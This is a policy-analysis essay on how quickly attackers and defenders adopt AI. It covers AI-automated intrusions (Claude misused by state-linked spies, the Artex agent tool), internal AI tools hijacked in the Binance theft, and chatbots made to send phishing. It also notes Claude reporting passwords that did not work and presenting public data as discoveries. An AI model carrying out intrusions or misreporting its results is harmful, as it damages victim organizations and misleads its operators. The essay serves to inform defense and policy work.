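Fraudsters seem to have moved from first use of AI to widespread use faster than the average business. AI was writing half of all spam by April 2025. Six months later, only a tenth of American businesses used it to produce goods and services. But that figure covers roofers and restaurants as well as firms whose main work is writing. Legitimate email marketing would be a fairer comparison, because a company could adopt AI for it almost as easily as a spammer could. The gap between fraud and similar lawful work is probably much smaller.

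The last stage is when effects appear in national statistics. Fraud and productivity have both grown in the United States since generative AI arrived, but they had other reasons to grow, and nobody has convincingly separated AI's contribution to either. Fraud is good evidence that harmful use can spread quickly when the organization it needs already exists, but weak evidence that large additional losses have arrived ahead of AI's benefits.

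The compounds could change this if automated conversation became cheaper than forced labor. A syndicate that no longer had to house and guard workers could approach far more people and would be harder for the police to find. It would still need accounts to receive the money, so how much harm it did would depend heavily on how well banks and cryptocurrency exchanges controlled those accounts.

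## How quickly did AI-driven cyberattacks spread?

AI-driven cyberattacks spread slowly for most of a year and then very fast. Anthropic reported the first large campaign in November 2025. There was still no sign of a large rise in attacks on September 22, 2026, but by the end of November 2026 security agencies in Britain and the United States were warning of one. The most likely reason is that a developer published a free tool in the summer of 2026 that contained much of the know-how for attacking with AI, so attackers no longer had to work it out for themselves.

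### From one spy campaign to a general alarm

Anthropic said that the spies in the November 2025 case, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. The group had built its own software to direct the model, a complementary investment that a state can afford more easily than most gangs.

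In spring 2026 AI models became much better at finding security flaws. Anthropic gave one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations first so that they could repair their software. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected a large number of such repairs. Its *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* urged organizations to get ready for security updates that would address decades of neglected problems. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform both attack and defense within months rather than years (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

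Events that summer suggested the models were already capable enough. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Taiwan's government confirmed an attack in July in which AI agents, working almost on their own, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. The security company Tenable counts it among seven related incidents in *The Agentic AI threat cluster*.

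As late as September 22, Martin wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the June warning, while nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. During those three months, AI's benefits in cybersecurity seemed to come before its harms, which would make the timing gap negative. But patches provide no protection until organizations install them, and many take weeks or months to do so.

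Less than two months later, on November 24, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, in which three of its staff described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two reports are compatible if the rise began in late September, or if it began earlier and victims took a few weeks to notice and report the attacks.

### How Artex spread

The most prominent tool in these attacks is Artex, a program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Artex has no AI model of its own. It is a ready-made complement that supplies what a model needs to carry out much of a break-in with little supervision.

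The FBI reported in a November 13 alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that the developer of Artex released it in July 2026 and that attackers had been using it since at least August. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, puts the release in August. On either date, attackers started using it less than two months after its release, and perhaps within a few weeks.

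The developer, a Chinese security engineer, said he had meant the tool for authorized testing and denied responsibility for crimes that others committed with it. He made the original unavailable on October 8. By then others had copied and modified it, and a paid edition existed, so removing the original did little to stop the spread.

Criminals and state-backed groups both used it. The FBI's alert describes attacks for profit on South Korean financial institutions, in which the attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people. It also describes an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other firms' computers. Microsoft attributed that attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, according to Greig. The attackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organizations. Stanton (2026) overstated this in *What is ARTEX?*, writing that the attack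 had enabled access to all of them, when the FBI mentioned only attempts.

In October, a group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China and calls Vapor Panda used Artex in a campaign against more than 200 organizations, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Artex was also reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission that month, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

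The FBI widened its warning on December 5. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes Artex as one example of a broader shift toward largely automated attacks, with campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. "Super intelligence" here means AI, a term the bureau uses because of an executive order from the Trump administration, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

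The table puts these events in order.

| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | State-linked spies | Anthropic reports their campaign against about 30 organizations |
| Spring 2026 | AI developers | Models become much better at finding security flaws |
| June 2026 | Governments | The Five Eyes warn of major changes within months |
| July 2026 | Hackers | AI agents take personnel records from Taiwan's government |
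| July or August 2026 | A security engineer | He publishes Artex |
| August 2026 | Various attackers | They begin to use Artex, if not earlier |
| September 22, 2026 | Software makers | They are issuing patches at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks |
| October 2026 | A China-linked group | It uses Artex in a campaign against more than 200 organizations |
| October 8, 2026 | The engineer | He removes the original, but copies remain |
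| November 13, 2026 | FBI | It warns about Artex |
| November 24, 2026 | NCSC | It reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |
| December 5, 2026 | FBI | It extends its warning to other AI attack tools |

State-linked attackers were therefore at least nine months ahead of the criminals who took up Artex, counting from Anthropic's report to August. Once the tool was public, both were using it within the same few months.

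### How many installations are there?

Researchers can count copies of Artex whose control pages are visible from the open internet. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 computers running such copies. The FBI's November alert gives a figure of over 1,600 for early November. Greig says this figure also comes from Censys, which may have updated its count. Neither figure includes copies behind firewalls or on private networks, so the FBI thinks the true number is probably much higher.

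ThreatRoundup, citing the news site The Hacker News, reports a later and much larger count of 8,427 visible control pages between June 1 and November 24. Of these, 7,596 (90 percent) first appeared after the developer had removed the original.

The larger figure counts every installation seen over almost six months, including any that had since disappeared, while the Censys figure appears to count those visible at about the same time. A copy that someone moves to a new server may also count twice. The difference between the figures therefore doesn't show that use grew fivefold in November. The tool was already spreading, and news of its misuse must have attracted people who had never heard of it, so the figures also don't show that removing the original made matters worse.

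Many of these installations belong to researchers studying Artex or to security teams using it for the testing it was made for. It is also hard to infer the number of crimes or the amount of damage from the counts, because one installation can attack hundreds of organizations while another sits unused. But the counts are good evidence that thousands of people could obtain and set up the tool within a few months.

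### Why one tool could shorten everyone's lag

Before Artex, an attacker who wanted AI to do most of the work had to build software to direct the model, as the spies of 2025 did. Let F be the cost of building it, c the cost of setting up a finished copy, and v what the attacker expects to gain. An attacker who has to build the software will bother only if

`v > F + c`

Once somebody publishes it, the condition becomes

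`v > c`

Suppose the software costs $100,000 to build and $1,000 to set up. Out of 500 groups, five expect to gain more than $101,000 from it and 300 expect to gain more than $1,000. Publishing the software raises the number of groups that will use it from five to 300, even if the AI models stay the same and nobody becomes more skilled. It also shortens the delay for later groups. If the software takes a year to build and a week to set up, the first group waits a year, but the other 299 can start using it a week after its release.

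Running an AI model costs money too, but some attackers avoid this expense by stealing access. According to Greig, Amazon described groups that used Artex to steal other people's access to AI models, which then covered the cost of further thefts. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access.

A firm can't copy another firm's reorganization so easily. An insurer might spend two years learning which claims an AI system can settle, when staff should overrule it and how to explain its decisions to customers. If the insurer published all its manuals, a rival could save some time but would still have to retrain its own staff, connect its own records and drop habits that no longer made sense.

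Artex needs less adjustment because many organizations run similar software and make the same mistakes with it. Attackers can also give up on any target where the tool fails, while the insurer has to make AI work in its only business.

Legitimate users benefit from packaged tools too. A programmer can start using a coding assistant in an afternoon, and a company's security team can use Artex to look for holes in its own systems as quickly as a criminal can. But the team then has to close the holes without breaking anything, and no downloaded tool will do that for it. The advantage therefore goes to whoever can buy or copy most of the complements, which is more often possible for a break-in than for running a company.

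### What the tool didn't supply

Artex and similar tools seem to have moved the bottleneck in ransomware attacks from breaking in to collecting ransoms. Some ransomware gangs now have more victims than they can deal with, according to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* similarly describes hackers with too little time to collect ransoms. The extra break-ins earn such gangs little, but an attack can shut down a company's computers even if the gang never collects a ransom.

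Skill also still matters, though people disagree about how much. The FBI says that Artex lets attackers with minimal technical expertise carry out complex operations against several targets at once. A CrowdStrike analyst told a conference that in one attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes (Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). But in *Keep going bro, you've got this*, Cisco's security research group Talos studied records that attackers' AI programs had left behind and found that an attacker's existing skill largely determines how much AI adds. Beginners could make things that worked but had trouble improving them.

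A packaged tool may improve a beginner's abilities more than an expert's, relative to what each could do before, yet the expert may still do far more harm with it. The tool gives a beginner enough help to break into a badly protected system, but an expert can recover when the tool gets stuck and knows what to do once inside.

### Did better models or the tool start the surge?

The main rival explanation is that models became cheaper and better. Criminals took up Claude for programming in January 2026, when companies were doing the same, and better models probably led both groups to do so. Better models could also explain the attacks in the autumn, and the NCSC credits both the models and the tools.

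The CrowdStrike analyst's account supports the tool as the explanation. He said, Johnson reports, that many attackers were using older models whose safeguards were easy to overcome. If those attackers could have used the same models earlier, a lack of access to AI had not held them back. Their adoption lag would be long measured from when they could first use the models but short measured from when they could download Artex, as we would expect if they had lacked a complement. But his remark covers only some of the attackers, and one autumn of evidence is too little to separate the effects of two changes that happened so close together.

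### How much of the rise is real?

None of the official warnings includes a total. Martin quotes the NCSC's "marked rise" without a figure, and ThreatRoundup notes that the FBI named no victims in December and gave no number of incidents. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency had confirmed five attacks involving AI agents, a small number for a country with so many banks. According to Skinner, the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

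The best numbers come from companies that respond to breaches. Kobie (2026) writes in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that Reuters surveyed 16 security firms, which reported that breaches had risen by 30 to 100 percent. She opens by saying that breaches have doubled, which is the top of that range. The sample is small, and all the firms profit when people fear hackers.

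Some of these firms were turning away paying customers, which is harder to dismiss. Guy Segal of the Israeli firm Sygnia realized his company had reached its limit when a client in Asia reported a breach on October 29, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Companies call for help because their systems are down or their data is gone, whether or not they suspect AI, so the rise in breaches is probably real. But the firms can't easily tell how many of the breaches would have happened without AI.

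Better reporting could explain part of the rise in attacks attributed to AI. Attacks that use Artex are especially easy to attribute because the tool sometimes leaves its name in the victim's records. An intruder who uses a less conspicuous tool, or who used one in 2025, might never be counted. Publicity also encourages people to look for such attacks. An FBI office's X post of the November alert drew more than five million views, according to Stanton.

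That same month, Microsoft's email service, several large banks and the American air traffic system all had serious failures within a few days. Many people wondered whether hackers were responsible, but where officials gave a cause, it was usually a technical fault. An FBI official saw no connection between the failures and Artex, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026). If victims of ordinary break-ins similarly assume that AI was involved, reports of AI attacks will rise faster than the attacks themselves.

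### Old weaknesses, noisy tools and human targets

The NCSC stresses that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It adds that the tools give attackers no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. But it also says the tools work faster, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. By helping attackers find many more vulnerable systems, the tools increase the number of attacks, and a large number of simple attacks can do a lot of harm.

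Attacks could rise so soon after a record summer of patching because the patches fixed newly found flaws, while attackers exploited old ones that organizations had left open, such as a forgotten password or a supplier's neglected website. Many of those organizations could have protected themselves years earlier.

Attackers may not depend on old weaknesses for much longer. On December 1 the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no planted flaws for them to find. The agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. This was a test and not a real attack, but the result makes it risky to assume that next year's attacks will resemble this year's.

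Current attack tools generate a lot of suspicious traffic, which makes them easy to detect and gives defenders an advantage, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. But detection helps only if someone reacts in time. The FBI says some attackers using Artex went from choosing a target to holding powerful access in under three hours. At that speed, attackers who set off an alarm at 2 a.m. would finish long before a security team arriving at 8 a.m. saw it.

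ThreatRoundup points out that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. This is compatible with the account of Amazon's security chief, quoted by Greig, of operations that run with minimal human intervention, since choosing a target may take only a minute. But human goals still limit how attackers use the tools. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but will not fundamentally change their goals. Attackers who want money, for example, will mostly target organizations that have it, even if their software could reach many others.

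### Why the criminal forums were quiet

The later of the two studies of criminal forums ends in July 2026, before the first known malicious use of Artex in August, so the surge doesn't contradict the studies' more modest findings.

The forum findings even fit the idea that a complement was missing. Attacks were not yet rising when Hughes and colleagues looked for serious AI-based malware for sale and found none. When a tool later appeared in free and paid versions, attackers adopted it within weeks.

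The attackers may also not be the people who post on these forums. Microsoft and CrowdStrike attributed two of the largest Artex campaigns to groups linked to China, which have no need to ask for advice in public. According to Johnson, CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. If each runs its tools around the clock, a few dozen groups could account for a large share of the rise, even if most forum members have not changed what they do. Forum posts from the autumn would help to settle this. A sudden increase in requests for help with Artex would suggest that ordinary criminals had joined in, while a continued absence of such requests would suggest that a small number of very active groups were responsible.

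## Do defenders put AI to work more slowly than attackers, and why?

Defenders have been quick to use AI to find security flaws but slow to let it repair systems that people are using. Searching for flaws takes little preparation, but a repair can shut down the system it is meant to protect. Somebody therefore has to test the repair, schedule it and take responsibility if it fails, and attackers can skip most of that work.

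Nobody seems to have used the same method to measure how long attackers and defenders take to adopt AI. The closest evidence comes from opinion surveys such as Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), in which 87 percent of more than 1,500 security professionals reported more AI-driven threats and few felt ready for them. Darktrace sells AI-based defenses, and feeling unprepared doesn't show who adopted AI first. The case that defenders are slower therefore depends on an argument about what each side risks and on a few incidents with known dates.

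### Why attackers can let AI act alone

The argument comes from Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In a September 2026 NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, he starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political.

Technical work usually gives a clear sign of success. As Martin summarizes the post, an attacker's program either gets in or it doesn't, and an AI agent can use that result to decide what to try next. Defenders often get no such sign. If a company tightens its firewall and nobody breaks in that month, the change may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have tried to break in.

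Defenders also have more to lose when an action fails. An attacker usually loses little from a failed attack, but defenders make their changes on live systems, where a faulty patch can cut off everyone who works from home and a firewall rule can block orders from customers. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He adds that some board members would see little difference between an outage caused by hackers and one caused by their own security staff.

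The break-even rule for a swindler's messages shows how much this matters. Suppose that an automatic repair is worth $2,000 to a company on average, because most repairs would never have prevented a break-in, and that a bad repair causes an outage costing $500,000. If the AI costs almost nothing to run, the company should let it act alone only if its chance of being right is

`p > 500,000 / (2,000 + 500,000) ≈ 99.6%`

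If the company can undo a bad repair within minutes, so that a mistake costs only $5,000, the threshold falls to about 71 percent. The backups, test systems and practice that make this possible are complementary investments. A company without them would be right to keep AI away from its live systems, no matter how good the model was.

Defenders also have to wait for approvals. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, repeats some of Chismon's examples, such as finding the money to replace an old server, or getting permission for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, points out that an attacker's AI system needs no budget cycle or supplier assessment. But Heaton, whose firm sells technology advice to small businesses, notes that a director can approve a patching window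 in an afternoon. So some of the delay comes from managers' priorities, which better AI won't change.

Chismon's argument is strongest for changes to live systems. It applies less to a software maker, which can run an AI-written fix through thousands of automated tests and check that it stops the original attack before any customer installs it. Some attackers also have a lot to lose if they fail. A spy who has spent a year inside a ministry's network may lose that access by setting off one alarm, and so has as much reason as the ministry to keep an unreliable AI agent under control.

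### Five tests for automation

Chismon advises organizations to start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarizing threat reports for human analysts. He proposes five tests for judging the risk of automating a task: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table states each test as a question and applies it to two invented cases.

| Test | Question | AI summarizes threat reports | AI changes a hospital's firewall |
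|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many systems can it affect? | None directly | The whole hospital network |
| Impact | What can a mistake do? | An analyst wastes time or misses a warning | Doctors can't open patient records |
| Criticality | How important are those systems? | Not very | Patients' lives may depend on them |
| Predictability | Do staff know what it will do? | Mostly, and an analyst reads the result | Not in a situation it hasn't met before |
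| Reversibility | Can staff undo a mistake? | Yes, by ignoring the summary | Yes, but perhaps too late for a patient |

*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, groups defensive uses of AI into hardening systems, detecting and investigating attacks, and responding automatically. By Chismon's tests, organizations should adopt AI first for investigation and last for automatic response, even though a quick response helps most when an attack is fast. Chismon says that making automatic responses safe enough is an unsolved problem. Banks have gone further with automatic responses in payments, where software can stop a suspicious transfer and the customer can correct a mistake with a phone call.

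### How long do known flaws stay open?

When a software maker publishes a repair, it also shows attackers where to look, because they can compare the new version with the old one. Hackers now use language models for this, according to a Google report described by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Organizations that haven't installed the repair are then in a race:

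days exposed = days until the repair is installed − days until attackers can use the flaw

Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a security patch and attackers need 20 days to work out an attack. The company is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the company is exposed for 28, although its staff are no slower than before.

In one case, security companies used AI to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites, and the flaws became public on October 21, 2026. By November 2, the web security company Cloudflare had seen hacking attempts surge into the millions, according to *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026). On November 17, an internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went down, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the patching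 that followed the PHP alert.

Attackers thus needed at most 12 days to start trying the flaws on a huge scale, while one of the world's best-equipped security agencies was apparently still patching after 27 days. The comparison is rough. The agency's network carried classified messages and was probably harder to reach from the internet than an ordinary website, so its staff may have had good reason to patch it later. A large number of attempts also doesn't mean that any succeeded, since one program can make millions and fail every time. It isn't clear whether the attackers used AI.

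Slow patching long predates AI-driven attacks. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware in March 2017, two months before the outbreak. WannaCry still reached an estimated three to 16 million computers, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), and it spread without human help or AI.

Attackers sometimes have a head start as well. Jones (2026), in *Security after signatures*, says that exploitation often begins before a flaw has a public identification number, so the attackers' time in the formula can be negative. Jones works for Darktrace, whose products look for unusual behavior instead of known flaws, and he gives no figure for how often this happens.

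Two other companies have measured how long attacks take. Chee reports that Microsoft found that attackers using AI need only minutes for steps that used to take days, such as stealing data and finding passwords. Palo Alto Networks described a break-in that took an AI system less than ten hours and would have taken several people about two weeks. Both companies sell security products. Their figures measure how fast attackers work once they have learned to use AI, but don't measure how long they took to learn.

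People with limited programming skill used AI to build EvilTokens, a criminal service, and then charged other hackers for help with email phishing. When Microsoft and its partners disrupted the service in September 2026, it was six months old and had affected 10,000 organizations in 120 countries. EvilTokens may not be typical, though, because it succeeded and nobody counts the services that failed.

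### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders adopted AI quickly for finding flaws. Besides the PHP discoveries, a startup called Calif used AI to help find a bug in Java, another very widely used language. Oracle, which owns Java, released an update, and on November 17 American officials urged organizations to install it. Many of that summer's record number of patches probably also began with AI discoveries, though the total doesn't show how many.

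People who look for flaws, like mathematicians, can check their results easily. If a model identifies a possible flaw, a researcher can test it on a spare computer without endangering anyone. Repairing the flaw is harder. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at creating patches as at exploiting bugs.

Each new patch also makes work for everyone who uses the software. Suppose a company's staff can test and install 20 updates a week, and 15 arrive. If AI doubles that to 30, the company falls behind by ten a week, and after 13 weeks it has 130 updates waiting, all of which attackers can study. Faster discovery can therefore leave a slow organization more exposed for a while, even as it protects those that install updates automatically.

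Organizations with a backlog of security flaws usually repair the most serious ones first. Siddharth Deshpande of Palo Alto Networks told Chee that this has become less safe because AI agents can combine several minor flaws into a major attack.

Patching in a hurry can itself cause outages. After the outages of November 2026, Mark Warner, a senior member of the US Senate's intelligence committee, said that AI was creating "enormous pressure" to patch flaws immediately and often all at once (Kitson 2026, *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*). He thought the evidence so far pointed to legitimate efforts to secure systems. The support for this is strong in the NSA's case, although the agency itself mentioned only scheduled maintenance, and much weaker for the other outages. Microsoft traced part of its failure to a defective network fix without saying what the fix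 was for, while JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. But even one outage caused by patching supports Chismon's point, since the patching disabled a network that no attacker had touched.

Safe repairs depend on people who know how an organization's systems fit together. Kalle Lyytinen, a professor at Case Western Reserve University, told AFP, in a report republished by Kitson, that companies are cutting the staff who maintain their systems and replacing some of them with AI. He thinks AI-written code is written without regard for the whole system, and that fewer and fewer people understand what it does. If he is right, some companies are spending money on AI while losing the intangible capital they need to use it for defense. The older manufacturers that adopted AI had a similar problem when they dropped management practices that worked.

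### Decoys and a national shield

Some defenses need almost none of this preparation. One example is a decoy, a file or account that looks valuable but has no legitimate use, such as a document full of fake passwords. Employees have no reason to open or use it, so when someone does, the security team gets a clear signal, which most defensive work lacks. Adding a decoy also doesn't change anything the business depends on.

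AI attackers fall for decoys more often than people do. Chee describes research by the security company Horizon3, published in June 2026, in which decoys fooled 21 AI models 78.5 percent of the time and human hackers 37 percent. Horizon3's chief executive says models tend to open files that look familiar because they learn from public security data, which is less useful than knowing how a particular organization arranges its network.

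Several decoys work better than one. If an attacker met three, and the chance of being fooled were the same and independent each time, an AI model would avoid all three in about 1 percent of attacks (0.215³) and a person in about 25 percent (0.63³). The chances probably aren't independent, because a model that recognizes one fake password file will be better at recognizing the next. Horizon3 has a commercial interest in these results, and its chief executive concedes that a capable attacker may recognize the decoys. Once decoys are common, developers of attack tools will have a reason to train their tools to avoid them.

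AI attackers had other weaknesses in the summer of 2026. Ensign InfoSecurity, another security company, tested ten leading models. All ten got into its test system, which the company called a "trivial task", but at least half then struggled to consistently steal passwords and move between systems. This gave defenders time to notice an intruder. However, the test covered models available in August, and by December two models had solved the hardest hacking test of Britain's AI Security Institute.

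Britain also plans to automate defense nationally through a program called Cyber Shield. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, some of its AI agents would look for weaknesses and others would contain or repair them, within limits set by each system's owner. Agents in different organizations would also share what they learned, so an attack on one hospital could help protect the rest. A defender who shares a discovery shortens other defenders' adoption lag, much as the developer of Artex did for attackers.

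The head of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, expects Cyber Shield to be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC admits to "significant delivery challenges". People at security companies told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would keep the system from working at full speed, and one asked what would happen to all the weaknesses it found. Their employers sell security products and may want a part in the program, but their doubts are consistent with the NCSC's own. Attackers took up Artex within two months of its release. They only had to download it, whereas each organization has to trust Cyber Shield before letting it change a live system.

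### Adopting AI can open a way in

A company that adopts AI, for defense or anything else, also gives attackers something new to exploit. The theft of about $6.34 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026 is the most expensive example so far.

According to Binance's preliminary account, an engineer downloaded a technical test containing malicious software during a fake recruitment process. The attackers then moved between developers' devices until they reached a service that authorizes transfers from the exchange's wallets, according to Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026). Binance's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of the engineers who worked on those wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). By November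 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

The account doesn't establish that an AI system planned or carried out the theft. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps, and that the only new element was that the victim had an AI tool they could hijack. They might have found another route without that tool. Binance was also still investigating, and a company in its position may prefer to draw attention to a clever attack rather than to an engineer who had too much access.

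The theft still shows how a victim can supply an attacker's complements. To make an internal AI tool useful, a company connects it to code, documents and other systems and gives it permission to use them. An intruder who takes over the tool immediately gets connections that an outsider could take years to build, and gains more if the company has built them well.

Less dramatic cases follow the same pattern. Heaton's firm describes a researcher who earned more than $50,000 by finding ways to make companies' customer-service chatbots send phishing emails from the companies' own trusted addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that security agencies in the Five Eyes countries warn about AI agents that have too much access and may act faster than people can review. Even a cautious company can be exposed, because its staff may use AI tools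 without approval. Heaton's firm cites an NCSC figure that 71 percent of employees have done so.

Carefully reviewing an AI tool before installing it delays adoption, but can prevent intruders from exploiting the tool's access. If a security team delays a defensive AI agent for three months to restrict its access, the company goes without the agent's protection from outside attackers during that time. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much access the agent needs.

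### A model of attackers' and defenders' adoption

A simple model shows how harm might develop if attackers adopt AI before defenders do. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people remain to adopt them. Let A be the share of attackers who use a new AI model effectively and D the share of targets that have defended themselves against it, with t the number of months since the model's release:

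`A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 6)/2))`

`D(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 18)/2))`

Half of the attackers have adopted the model after six months, and half of the targets have defended themselves after 18. Each group goes from 10 to 90 percent in about nine months. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Harm is proportional to the attackers who can use the model times the targets still open to them:

`H(t) = A(t) × (1 − D(t))`

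A harm of 100 percent would mean that every attacker uses the model and no target has a defense. The last column of the table adds a second AI model, released in month 12, that opens new weaknesses. Each side adopts it as slowly as it adopted the first.

| Month | Attackers using the first model | Targets defended against it | Harm from the first model | Harm from both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
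| 0 | 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 95% | 5% | 91% | 95% |
| 18 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 24 | 100% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 36 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 5% |

With one model, harm peaks after a year, when nearly all attackers have adopted the model and hardly any targets have caught up. A year later the harm has almost disappeared, although every attacker still has the model. With a second model, harm stays close to its peak for another year.

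The total harm from one model is about equal to 12 months of harm at the full rate, which is the gap between the two curves. If defenders caught up six months sooner, the total would fall by almost half, but the peak would fall only from 91 to 67 percent. Even a successful effort to speed up defense could therefore look disappointing when harm peaks.

If new models keep arriving at regular intervals, each one adds roughly the same total, so the long-run average is

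average harm ≈ gap between attackers and defenders / interval between models

With a 12-month gap, harm averages 50 percent if a new model arrives every two years, receding between models, but averages 100 percent and never recedes if one arrives every year. AI models became much better at finding flaws in spring 2026, and the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* followed in December, so the real interval between models may be less than a year. But not every new model exposes new weaknesses. If a company responds to the first model by replacing old software and requiring more than a password to log in, it will also be better protected against the second.

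Defenders may also speed up when attacks increase, an effect the model leaves out. Trent (2026), in *How AI-Powered Attacks Are Accidentally Making Systems More Secure*, argues that some organizations are strengthening their systems faster because attackers keep exposing the gaps. A board that refused to replace an old server in August may approve the replacement in November, after an attack shuts down a competitor for a week. If defenders respond this way, harm would peak earlier and fall faster than in the table, though only after attacks had harmed some organizations.

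The model's least realistic assumption is that attackers and targets meet at random, when in fact attackers pick the targets that are easiest to break into. Suppose ransomware gangs can handle 50 victims a month and 1,000 companies are open to attack. If 900 of them improve their defenses, the gangs can still find 50 victims among the remaining 100. The number of victims starts to fall only when fewer than 50 open companies are left, and until then the slowest defenders suffer nearly all the harm. Better-defended companies can still be harmed, for instance when attackers break into a supplier whose software they trust.

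A few groups that adopt AI early can also cause widespread harm before most attackers use it, because they can attack many organizations. Economic benefits depend much more on how quickly the average company adopts AI. If 5 percent of equally large companies use AI to raise their output by 20 percent, national output rises by only 1 percent. Harm could therefore come first even if the average attacker adopted AI no faster than the average company.

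## Do hands-on skill and organization delay AI-assisted weapons?

Weapons programs have needed years of practice and competent management as well as information, and no study has yet shown AI replacing the practice or the management. In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI gave beginners a modest advantage at best. But that trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer models give better advice. A small advantage also matters more in weapons development than in fraud, because a single biological attack could kill a great many people.

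### Why instructions are not enough

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is learned by practice and hard to put in writing. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, gives a harmless example in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire, a material used in lasers, that were so good that Western scientists suspected them of inventing the results. The Soviet method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a visiting scientist showed his British colleagues, who had used animal grease, that he greased the thread with oil from his skin. They still needed about a year of practice to match him, so a correct written instruction to grease the thread would have been of little use.

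*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes how individuals, teams and organizations hold such knowledge. Individuals have skills they may not know they have. A team that works together develops communal knowledge that no member has in full, and most of it disappears if the team splits up. Organizations have working habits that help or hinder learning. All of this is intangible capital that a group can't download.

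She and a colleague interviewed former weapons scientists from the Soviet Union and the United States. In one Soviet case, an institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and detailed protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. It filled the gaps in its knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work with its staff, and adapting the process to local equipment and skills took a further three years of experiments. The factory had this adoption lag even though it was a state facility with money, legal protection and help from the inventors.

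Other programs were no quicker. The leading virologists recruited to Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s, still spent about five years learning weapons work from scientists at another site. American scientists, who had nobody to learn from, told her they needed about two decades. By her account, the Soviet Union and the United States are the only countries that succeeded, and their success was limited.

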